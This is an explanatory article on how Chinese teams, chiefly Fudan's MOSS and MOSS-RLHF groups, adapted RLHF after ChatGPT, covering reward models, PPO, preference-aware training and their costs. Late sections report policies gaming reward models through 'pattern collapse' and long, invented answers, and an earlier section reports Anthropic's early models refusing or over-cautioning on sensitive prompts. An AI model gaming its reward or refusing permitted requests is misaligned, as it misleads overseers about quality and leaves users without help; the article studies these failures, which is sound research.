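# How Chinese groups rebuilt reinforcement learning from human feedback after ChatGPT

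## What was publicly known about RLHF when ChatGPT appeared?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgements of their answers. People compare answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, on those judgements to give any answer a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way and released it to the public at the end of November 2022. In 2023 Fudan University in Shanghai, the companies Zhipu AI and Baichuan, and other Chinese groups set out to train their own models this way, working largely from what OpenAI and its rival Anthropic had published.

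OpenAI never published a paper on ChatGPT. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2022) described the method in a few paragraphs, saying it was the same as for InstructGPT, an earlier instruction-following model, with slight differences in data collection. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with the help of model-written suggestions. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted to dialogue. To collect comparisons, it took chats between trainers and the bot, randomly picked one of the bot's messages, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. The post does not give dataset sizes, model size or training settings.

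Chinese researchers used the InstructGPT paper as the closest thing they had to a manual. In a 2023 review for the *Proceedings of the Frontier Forum* of the Chinese National Conference on Computational Linguistics (CCL), Hang Yan, Xipeng Qiu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan wrote that OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's technical approach, but that the InstructGPT paper gave the general idea. It took a base model and trained it on human preferences until it followed instructions. By the summer of 2023, several teams had done something similar with open base models and had partly reproduced ChatGPT's performance. Yan and colleagues were cautious about these results, citing Berkeley research which found that such models scored well mainly because their answers looked like ChatGPT's, while their knowledge and reasoning lagged behind.

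In early 2023 the InstructGPT recipe was what people had, and the Chinese research of that year is hard to understand without its details. Newer methods have since appeared. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists three that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) presents the algorithm behind InstructGPT as background to a method that removes its clipping.

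### Demonstrations and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022) started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in internet text. A model that does this well can continue a text plausibly, but doing what a user asks is a different skill. The paper adds three stages of training to teach the model this second skill.

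Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them write good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from customers using OpenAI's web interface, and the contractors made up the rest. The training set held about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over this data. The model was overfitting after one pass as measured by loss on held-out examples, the usual test, but further passes still improved its reward model scores and human ratings.

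The reward model needs a different kind of data. Its raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. OpenAI's labelers did not judge pairs one at a time. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. About 33,000 prompts went into this set. To build the reward model, the team took a language model, removed the final layer that normally produces word probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs one number. Training then minimizes, for each pair, the loss

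$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $r_l$ the score of the other. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first answer.

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the reward model gives the labeler's choice a probability of $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeler had preferred the other answer, the probability would have been only 0.18 and the loss 1.70, and training would have pushed the two scores about four and a half times as hard. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, because it depends only on the difference. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations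 averaged zero.

Two practical details, batching and reward model size, mattered to anyone who wanted to copy this. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them into one large dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same training batch solved the problem. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every experiment. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and it greatly increased the compute needed for the next stage.

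The reward model's score is also only a rough estimate of what a person would like, because the people it learns from disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When the team trained reward models on some labelers and tested them on others, the models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The models had therefore learned something more general than the habits of particular contractors.

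### The reinforcement learning stage

In the last stage, the SFT model becomes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model that is learning to act. It receives a prompt and generates a complete answer, which the reward model scores. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage, which needs no human labels.

Left to maximize the score freely, a policy will tend to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The reward model has learned from answers of a certain kind, and its scores mean little for text that looks quite different. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. The policy's reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

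$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy assigns to the answer, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the reference model. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is why the term is called the KL penalty.

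For example, an answer might have a score of 2.0 and a gap of 4 between the two log-probabilities, which means the policy is about 55 times as likely as the reference model to produce it. A KL weight of 0.05 subtracts 0.2 from the score, leaving a reward of 1.8. A weight of 0.001 subtracts only 0.004. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, which would subtract 0.08.

The score comes only at the end of an answer, which may be hundreds of tokens long, so the algorithm has to estimate how much each token contributed to it. It does this with another model, the critic (or value model), which predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. These predictions are used to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went with that token than expected at that point. If the critic predicts 1.0 before a token and 1.3 after it, and the token itself brings no reward or penalty,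 the simplest estimate of its advantage is 0.3.

That simple estimate is only as accurate as the critic. One can instead wait for the actual reward and subtract the earlier prediction, but then everything that happens later in the answer adds noise to the estimate for this token. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the main Fudan study of the subject, explains the usual compromise, generalized advantage estimation. This method averages the estimates for every possible waiting time, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each further step. Only the critic's next prediction counts when $\lambda = 0$, while the estimate uses the full reward and is noisiest when $\lambda = 1$.

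The algorithm that turns advantages into updates is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tried on tasks such as simulated robot control. In plain terms, PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, within limits. It maximizes the average over tokens of

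$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$ and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer. The clip function cuts $\rho_t$ off at the edges of the interval. Ouyang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

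Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15. The ratio is 1.5 and the clipped ratio is 1.2, so the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability further would not increase the objective, so this token no longer contributes to the gradient. If the advantage is −1 instead, the two candidates are −1.5 and −1.2, the minimum is −1.5, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down at full strength. The formula takes a minimum rather than only clipping because this removes the reward for going too far in a promising direction while still allowing mistakes to be corrected. The ratio can still move past the limit, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens affect it.

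PPO needs clipping because it makes several updates from one batch of answers. The InstructGPT team split each batch of 512 answers into eight groups of 64 and used them one after another, so by the second group the policy already differed slightly from the model that had generated the answers. Clipping compares the policy only with its own version from a few updates earlier, and over a long run many small permitted changes can still add up to a large one. The separate KL penalty discourages this drift by comparing the policy with the SFT model throughout the run.

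### Why PPO needs four models at once

PPO uses four models on every batch. The policy produces the answers, the reward model scores them, the reference model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty, and the critic supplies the predictions for the advantages. Training then updates the policy and the critic. Because the updated policy generates the next batch, the answers and scores can't be prepared in advance. Zheng and colleagues name the need to coordinate four models as one reason why PPO is hard to scale up.

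A rough calculation shows how much more memory PPO needs than SFT. Ouyang and colleagues report using 16-bit weights with a 32-bit master copy, and the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each parameter. If those averages are also 32-bit, each parameter being trained takes about 16 bytes, against 2 bytes for a frozen one. SFT on a model of 7 billion parameters then needs about 112 gigabytes before any text goes through it. PPO with four models of that size, two of them frozen, needs about 252 gigabytes. OpenAI reduced the memory needed by using a reward model and a critic of only 6 billion parameters each, with the critic starting as a copy of the reward model. Its largest run still involved 362 billion parameters across the four models.

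### The pre-training term, and what the method achieved

The first InstructGPT runs had a side effect. As the policy got better at pleasing labelers, it got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reduced it by continuing GPT-3's original training alongside PPO. They added to the objective the term

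$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right],$$

which rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary text from the GPT-3 training data. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8, and the runs used eight times as many pre-training examples as PPO episodes. The team also tried the obvious alternative, a heavier KL penalty, and found it worse. It cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the test scores. The mixture did not remove the tax entirely either, since the model still trailed GPT-3 on two reading comprehension sets and on translation.

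The results explain why so many groups wanted to copy the method. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%. The training also took little compute by the standards of the field. For the largest model, the SFT stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second) and the reinforcement learning run took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself.

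While producing training data, OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of everything else, including harmlessness. As a result, the models followed instructions in most cases even if doing so could cause harm, which Ouyang and colleagues called perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had published more on that side of the problem. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) set the goal of an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. OpenAI's InstructGPT team also adopted these three words, and they recur in nearly every Chinese paper of 2023. The paper also compared training signals. Models that learned to rank answers did much better than models that learned to imitate good ones, and they often gained more from increased size. Models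 that learned only to classify single answers as good or bad did about as well as the models that learned to imitate. These results favor collecting comparisons, although they concern how well a model recognizes good behavior, not how well it behaves.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) followed in April 2022 and described the full pipeline. Crowdworkers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and chose between two answers at each turn. They chose the better answer in conversations about helpfulness and the more harmful one in red-teaming conversations, where they tried to provoke harmful output. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Some 20 prolific workers supplied most of the early data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers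 only about 63% of the time, well below the agreement among OpenAI's labelers.

Anthropic's training, unlike OpenAI's, had no SFT stage on human-written answers. It started from a model that had learned to behave as if a set of exemplary dialogues were always in its prompt. Bai and colleagues also used PPO, but with a KL weight of 0.001, a twentieth of OpenAI's. The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty came to less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. A group that read both papers in early 2023 found one team relying on the KL penalty and another almost doing without it, but no experiment showing which choice would suit a smaller model.

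Bai and colleagues tested how far a reward model can be trusted. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one of them and scored its answers with both. The two scores rose together for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that they diverged, with the reward model used to train the policy giving the higher scores, so part of the measured progress was the policy fitting that reward model's quirks. Larger reward models were more robust. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

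As part of the remedy, Anthropic kept collecting comparisons. For about five weeks it had crowdworkers compare answers from its newest policies, and it retrained the reward model and the policy roughly every week, so that the reward model's training data included the kind of high-scoring answers it would have to evaluate. To check that the gain did not come simply from more data, the team trained two models on datasets of equal size, one with only early comparisons and one that also included newer ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. This was useful for a university laboratory to know but hard to act on, because it requires a standing workforce of labelers.

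Bai and colleagues also found that their early policies answered anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, for instance by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. They traced this to their own data. Workers in the red-teaming conversations had picked the worse answer at each turn, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but seldom what a good reply to a harmful request looks like. The policy could therefore score well simply by refusing. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts eased the problem.

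The results of RLHF also depended on model size. Anthropic's models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well or better on standard tests after RLHF, while its small models did worse and were generally harder to keep stable during training. Bai and colleagues put the boundary at about 10 billion parameters. Many of the open models that academic groups could afford to train in 2023 were smaller than that.

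The data was probably the most useful thing Anthropic published. Bai and colleagues released the helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised the harmlessness comparisons for later. Each line of the complete set, known as HH-RLHF, holds two texts, one marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". Anyone with a language model and the loss function above could train a reward model on it. In September 2022 Anthropic added the records of about 40,000 attacks on its models, which it described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Bai and colleagues argued that companies should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and publish it, because the usual objection, that language models can do harm, does not apply to such data. In the same paper they warned that the training method could be used for censorship.

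*Constitutional AI*, which Yuntao Bai and Jared Kaplan drafted, belongs to the same line of work but came out in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT. It replaces human labels for harm with a short list of written principles. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using these principles. Later, a model also picks the less harmful of two answers, which produces preference pairs without crowdworkers. Humans still supply the comparisons for helpfulness.

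### What was missing

OpenAI put InstructGPT's model card, samples of the models' output and its instructions to labelers in a public repository, but kept the training code, demonstrations and comparisons private. In a footnote to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its January announcement of InstructGPT, OpenAI disclosed that the models it served to customers were trained with a slightly different method from the published one, which it would describe in a later publication. OpenAI then made further changes for ChatGPT.

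Chinese groups also needed comparisons of Chinese answers to train a reward model, or at least good evidence that preferences learned in English carry over to Chinese. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published Chinese comparisons. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, and Anthropic had relied on crowdworkers in the United States. There was also little evidence that preferences carry over. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages and printed a French example, but they did not measure the effect, and the model often replied in English.

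The hardest thing to find was advice on what to do when a run goes wrong. Ouyang and colleagues list many of their settings, down to the decay rate for averaging the weights, but their list for the reinforcement learning stage omits $\lambda$, the factor that governs the advantage estimate. They also say little about models they abandoned. Bai and colleagues are more open. They concede that they had little experience with reinforcement learning on large models, ran into stability problems, made only rudimentary searches for good settings and stopped some runs early when they became unstable. They add that experienced practitioners know many tricks that can greatly improve stability, but they don't name any.

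That is a serious omission in reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues point to research on PPO from before its use in chatbots, which found that much of the algorithm's advantage may come from small coding choices that papers rarely discuss. Someone who knew the formulas but not those choices could write a correct implementation that still failed, and each attempt on a large model takes a great deal of computing time. Zheng and colleagues say this kept many researchers from attempting the reinforcement learning stage at all.

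## Did Fudan's MOSS chatbot use RLHF?

MOSS did not use RLHF. Xipeng Qiu's team at Fudan trained the chatbot by supervised fine-tuning alone and opened it to the public in February 2023. For the next version, the team added preference-aware training, which fine-tunes the model on answers tagged with quality scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues write in *MOSS*, their 2024 paper on the project, that they used no human annotation and no reinforcement learning algorithms to build the assistant. They trained one version with PPO, but only to compare it with their own method.

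When MOSS launched in 2023, the team told users that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, while MOSS learned by talking to humans and other AI models. EEPW's *复旦开源首个「中国版ChatGPT」MOSS* (2023), an article on a Chinese electronics site, repeated the point when the code came out in April. In practice, OpenAI's models wrote nearly all the conversations that MOSS learned from.

### The launch

MOSS, named after a computer in the Chinese science fiction film *The Wandering Earth*, went online on the evening of 20 February 2023. Qian (2023) noted in *Fudan University Releases China's First ChatGPT-Like Bot for Public Testing* that the university had released its chatbot to the public before Baidu and other companies. Demand overwhelmed the server almost immediately, and the lab limited access to people with invitation codes. According to TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, the team apologized,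 called MOSS very immature, and said that an academic lab could not build a model as capable as ChatGPT.

The 2024 paper describes training MOSS on the prompts users typed but mentions no use of their ratings, although some of the publicity could easily have led readers to think that MOSS used RLHF. Qi Zhang, whom TechNode describes as a core member of the team, told the news outlet Yicai that MOSS had followed in ChatGPT's footsteps almost entirely, and that the team had opened it to the public mainly to gather data from real users. The site let users like or dislike each answer, a simple kind of human feedback. In SHINE's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like chatbot 'achieves fundamental functions'* (2023), the lead developer, Tianxiang Sun, said that the quality of this feedback varied.

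The team told China Daily that it hoped to publish the model around the end of March. In April, Qiu told a forum that the release would come in the middle of that month, according to Shanghai Daily's *Fudan's ChatGPT-like bot MOSS to be open source in mid-April* (2023). On 21 April the team released three main models: the base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning, and a fine-tuned version that could also use tools such as a search engine. The team, which publishes its models under the name OpenMOSS, lists the preference model and the final preference-trained chatbot as coming in the near future. The MOSS models released that April had therefore not been through RLHF or preference-aware training.

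### Conversations written by OpenAI's models

The Fudan group had little computing power when ChatGPT appeared, so it decided to work on data. In Sun's account, as EEPW relays it, the group built a prototype called OpenChat 001 in January. The group copied user prompts from the appendix of an OpenAI paper and used text-davinci-003, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold to developers, to expand them into about 400,000 conversations. The group then fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model for writing program code, on those conversations.

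Fudan University's *复旦团队发布MOSS模型，研究成果将开源* (2023), an article in the university newspaper, describes a test of the prototype a few days before the Chinese New Year. Sun typed a question in Chinese and received a correct answer in English, although Chinese made up less than 0.1% of the training data at that point. The team took this as a sign that knowledge could pass from one language to the other, which mattered because good Chinese text was much scarcer than English.

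The team built MOSS by taking the 16-billion-parameter CodeGen model and continuing its pre-training on more text, most of it Chinese. Sun and colleagues wanted more than 10 billion parameters, because research on larger models suggested that some abilities appear only above that size, but they also wanted a model small enough to fine-tune on a single machine with eight A100 processors. Pre-training took two months on 128 A100s, which Shanghai AI Laboratory provided. The February version had been trained on only about 30 billion tokens of Chinese, and the April version on about 100 billion.

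The first round of fine-tuning required a large set of conversations, and the team could not afford to pay people to write them. The team wrote 188 seed prompts by hand, in English and Chinese. Of these, 130 asked for help with something and 58 tested honesty, mostly whether the chatbot could correctly state its name, developer and abilities. The team then used a technique called Self-Instruct, in which it showed text-davinci-003 eight prompts, asked for eight more, and repeated this with different examples. The new prompts tended to drift from the originals, so for the first 50 rounds all the examples came from the handwritten set.

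This method did not work for harmful requests because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to be harmless, and the team found it hard to get it to write aggressive prompts. The team instead used about 39,000 of Anthropic's published red-teaming prompts, all in English. Together with the synthetic prompts, the total was about 1.2 million.

Each prompt became the opening of a conversation. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a profile of MOSS, with a name, a birthday, and a list of things it could and could not do. The instructions also said that MOSS should give long, well-organized, polite answers and refuse unethical requests with an explanation, while the user should be brief and ask follow-up questions. Text-davinci-003 then wrote the conversation one round at a time. The team trained their model on these conversations for two passes and put it online as the February chatbot.

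MOSS's users gave the team the real prompts it had been missing. After removing duplicates and very short entries, Sun and colleagues had about 100,000. More than half were open-ended factual questions, and 13.5% were about code. According to Sun's account in EEPW, real Chinese users' requests differed noticeably from those described in OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. The team chose about 10,000 of the prompts as new seeds and repeated the procedure with gpt-3.5-turbo, the newly released model behind ChatGPT. The model now wrote both sides of each conversation under separate instructions, producing about 1.1 million conversations.

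Sun and colleagues say this gave the training data the same distribution as real use, but their tables don't fully support that. Role-playing accounts for 5% of the user prompts but 23% of the training conversations. The team chose its seeds for difficulty as well as frequency, which may explain the gap.

Sun and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on about 1,200 held-out user prompts. It won about 70% of comparisons with the version from the first round, and about as many with Chinese Alpaca, an open model with 13 billion parameters. Against its teacher, gpt-3.5-turbo, it won 26.86%, tied 31.89% and lost 41.25%. The team describes the evaluations as automatic but doesn't name the judge, so it's unclear how closely the verdicts match human preferences. Still, a university team with no paid annotators had a model that matched or beat its teacher on more than half of the prompts.

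### The preference model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate every example equally. To teach the model which answers were better, the team needed a preference model, its term for a reward model, and preference pairs to train it.

The team also produced its preference data without human labelers. It took 113,000 further conversations and replaced the last reply in each with answers from six models: four older OpenAI models of increasing ability, gpt-3.5-turbo, and the fine-tuned MOSS. Six answers can be paired in 15 ways, so this gave about 1.7 million pairs. GPT-4 picked the better answer in each pair. The team then turned a copy of the fine-tuned MOSS into the preference model, using the same method and loss as OpenAI had used for InstructGPT's reward model.

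The MOSS preference model agreed with GPT-4 on 96.6% of the pairs in the validation set. OpenAI's reward models had reached only about 72%, but OpenAI's labelers had ranked answers that were often close in quality. In the MOSS data, one answer in a pair might come from gpt-3.5-turbo and the other from text-ada-001, OpenAI's smallest instruction-following model. A preference model could get most such pairs right just by recognizing which model had written which answer. Sun and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the large differences in quality between the six models.

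They chose such easy pairs because of preliminary experiments in which they sampled several answers from the same fine-tuned model, as OpenAI had done. Even the best publicly available models had difficulty telling which answer was better, so their labels would have been unreliable training data. But the researchers then used the preference model to score replies in the fine-tuning data, all of which gpt-3.5-turbo had written. Telling good answers from mediocre ones is harder when they all come from one model, and the 96.6% figure is not evidence that the preference model could do it.

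It is also not entirely clear which data the team used when. The description OpenMOSS published with the models lists about 180,000 preference conversations, with replies generated by the fine-tuned MOSS, and does not mention the five other models. The 2024 paper may describe a dataset that the team rebuilt after the April release.

### Preference-aware training

Sun and colleagues used their preference model to label training data, rather than to run PPO as in OpenAI's recipe. They drew 100,000 conversations at random from the fine-tuning data, scored the last reply in each, and sorted the conversations by score into six groups. They labeled the groups 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and inserted each conversation's label just before its last reply. They then fine-tuned MOSS on these labeled conversations for two passes, using the ordinary next-token loss.

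For example, a user might ask how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt. One reply in the data says only to wash it. The preference model gives this reply a low score, so the training text has a tag for quality 20 between the question and the reply. Another reply says to rinse the stain in cold water, work in some detergent and wait before washing, and it gets a tag for quality 100. The chatbot learns to produce short, unhelpful replies after the first tag and careful ones after the second. When someone uses the chatbot, the software always inserts the tag for 100 before the chatbot answers.

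The tags let the model learn from bad answers. Plain fine-tuning on a poor reply teaches the model to write poor replies, but with tags it learns what a poor reply looks like and to associate it with a low tag. Sun and colleagues call the method a variant of hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning technique that trains a robot on a failed attempt as if whatever it achieved had been the goal. MOSS uses the relabeling without the reinforcement learning. During this stage, the model generates no answers, and no algorithm adjusts it to earn a higher score.

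A short formula shows what the method can achieve. If the model learns the tagged data perfectly, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the top tag is

$$\pi(y \mid x, s=100) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\; P(s=100 \mid x, y)}{P(s=100 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is how often the answer occurs in the data without regard to tags, and $P(s=100 \mid x, y)$ is the chance that such an answer gets the top tag. Suppose half the replies to some kind of question are brief, 30% are average and 20% are detailed, and that 5%, 10% and 60% of them respectively earn a 100. Under the top tag the model should then give a detailed reply about 69% of the time instead of 20%.

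The method therefore shifts the model toward the better replies in its existing data. If the data contains no good replies, the top tag can't produce one. PPO doesn't have this limit, because it samples new answers from the policy and trains the policy toward those that score well. Preference-aware training doesn't search for high-scoring answers, so it can do without a KL penalty, but it still inherits the preference model's mistakes. If the preference model overrates long replies, the chatbot will learn to associate the top tag with length.

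### How it compared with PPO

Sun and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned MOSS with PPO, using the same prompts and preference model. They used InstructGPT's objective without the pre-training term. Their settings closely followed OpenAI's, with a clip limit of 0.2 and a KL weight of 0.02. They made one pass through the prompts in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of one millionth for both the policy and the critic.

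The team then compared the three versions in pairs on the same set of about 1,200 user prompts. PPO and preference-aware training each beat supervised fine-tuning alone by between 4 and 15 percentage points. Wins, ties and losses each made up between 27% and 42% of the prompts in every comparison. The gap between PPO and preference-aware training was less than 5 points, which could be chance with this number of prompts, and Sun and colleagues call the two methods comparable.

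This is reasonable evidence that a team in Fudan's position lost little by leaving out PPO, but weaker evidence about PPO in general. PPO depends heavily on its settings, and Sun and colleagues report only one configuration and no search for a better one. The preference model may also have hurt PPO more than the rival method, since PPO requires it to rank many answers from one policy, which it was not trained to do. The team did not publish a comparison between the preference-trained MOSS and gpt-3.5-turbo, so it is unknown how much of the gap to ChatGPT this stage closed.

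Even the PPO version was not RLHF in the strict sense, because the preferences came from GPT-4. It was closer to the method Anthropic used for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*.

### Why the team avoided RLHF

Sun and colleagues give three reasons: the cost of annotation, the cost of computing and the difficulty of finding settings that work.

The first is the cost of human labels, for demonstrations as well as preferences. A university department could not easily pay for a labeling workforce like OpenAI's. This explains why the team turned to AI feedback, but not why it avoided PPO. The comparison run shows that PPO can use GPT-4's preferences just as well as human ones.

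The computing resources required are a better argument against PPO itself. The team had chosen the size of MOSS so that one machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors, 640 gigabytes in all, could fine-tune it. Under the same memory assumptions as for InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning of a 16-billion-parameter model takes about 256 gigabytes. PPO with four models of that size takes about 576, which would leave little memory for the calculations themselves. Preference-aware training needs the preference model once, to score the data, and then uses the same computing resources as ordinary fine-tuning.

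The remaining objection is that RLHF is sensitive to its settings and therefore hard to tune. This fits Anthropic's earlier reports of unstable runs, and each failed run would have used processor time that the team had to borrow. The team's own PPO run did improve the model with settings close to OpenAI's, so the difficulty could be overcome. But the paper gives no date for that run, and by the time the team submitted the paper in December 2023, their Fudan colleagues had published a detailed study of PPO with working code. A group starting from the InstructGPT paper in February had much less guidance.

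The team also considered rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to each question and the preference model picks the best. This needs no reinforcement learning either, but answering each user request takes several times as much computation. That was a serious drawback for a site whose server had failed under its first wave of visitors.

### MOSS and MOSS-RLHF

Much of the confusion comes from a second project with nearly the same name. In July 2023 Fudan researchers released MOSS-RLHF, a set of code and models for training with PPO. Readers could easily take the headline of Jiqizhixin's announcement, *FudanNLP团队最新成果,借助RLHF实现人类对齐的MOSS-RLHF来了* (2023), as news of an improved chatbot. The article credits Tao Gui and Qi Zhang's group, whereas Qiu led the chatbot team. But both groups belong to Fudan's natural language processing lab, the projects share several authors, and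 Zhang had spoken to the press about MOSS in February.

The project page for OpenLMLab's *MOSS-RLHF* lists reward models for Chinese and English, an analysis of how PPO works internally, and the code for a more stable variant called PPO-max. These are tools for other developers to use on their own fine-tuned models. The MOSS chatbot had been public for almost five months when the page appeared.

Chinese-language descriptions of the chatbot added to the confusion. Alibaba Cloud's *MOSS-MOON-003-SFT*, a product page for developers who want to run the model, says that MOSS went through "human preference training" (人类偏好训练), although the preferences in the 2024 paper came from GPT-4. The same sentence calls the training with tools "plugin-augmented learning" (插件增强学习), and the last four characters of that phrase are also a common Chinese term for reinforcement learning. The page offered the fine-tuned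 version from April, which had not been trained on preferences from either humans or GPT-4.

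## Why did ordinary PPO break down on language models?

In the Fudan experiments, ordinary PPO broke down because it raised the reward model's score without making the answers better. The optimization ran smoothly, but the policy drifted toward a few fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Zheng and colleagues named this failure "pattern collapse" in July 2023. Most of them worked in Fudan's natural language processing group, and some were at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

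Until then, researchers had used PPO mostly for games and automation, as Jiqizhixin noted when the study appeared, and nobody in China had published a full study of how to keep it stable on language models. PPO is difficult to use on language because the policy chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. Zheng and colleagues expected trial and error with the settings to give poor results, so they looked for measurements that distinguish a good run from a bad one.

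### The models and the data

All the models in the main experiments had 7 billion parameters. The English ones started from LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers in February 2023, and the Chinese ones from OpenChineseLLaMA, a version of LLaMA further pre-trained on Chinese text.

The team trained the English reward model on 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. For Chinese, it hired professional annotators, who labeled 39,000 pairs, 31,000 of them on helpfulness. About 30,000 of the 39,000 went into training. Both reward models used InstructGPT's pairwise loss plus a term, borrowed from Anthropic, that trained them to imitate the preferred answer. Training ran for 1,000 steps, slightly more than one pass through the data.

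Zheng and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments in Chinese. They fine-tuned OpenChineseLLaMA on a million instruction examples, 600,000 of them multi-turn conversations. As OpenAI had, they initialized the four PPO models from this fine-tuned model and the reward model. The prompts were 28,000 queries the team had assembled by hand, 20,000 on helpfulness and 8,000 on harmlessness. At each step the policy generated 128 answers, and the team updated the policy and critic on 32 at a time. The policy's learning rate was half the peak rate in the MOSS team's PPO run.

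Each machine had eight 80-gigabyte A100 processors, enough to hold all four models. To save time, the team ran most comparisons on a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped each run once the team had enough results. The July release from OpenLMLab left out the Chinese SFT model, so outsiders could not repeat the main experiments exactly.

### What the reward models got wrong

The team looked at the test pairs on which the reward models' scores differed most from the annotators' preferences. In the Chinese pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to much longer answers that were made up to varying degrees. One prompt asked who Zou Kai is. The better answer correctly describes him in one sentence as a gymnast from Sichuan, born in 1988, who won Olympic and world titles. The worse answer, which the reward model scored significantly higher, describes him as the most decorated gymnast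 in Chinese history, born in Hunan in 1981, who competed at the Sydney Olympics.

The English reward model made a different mistake by giving low scores to answers in which the language model admitted that it lacked information. When a user asked for a recipe for the Iraqi dish kleicha, annotators preferred the answer in which the language model asked for more details. The reward model scored the other answer higher because it looked helpful, even though it confidently described kleicha, a filled pastry, as a porridge.

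These are a few of the worst cases, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how common such errors were. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, provides better evidence of a length bias. They had people improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the reward model favored the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges. This kind of error matters a great deal in reinforcement learning because writing more is much easier for a policy to learn than getting facts right.

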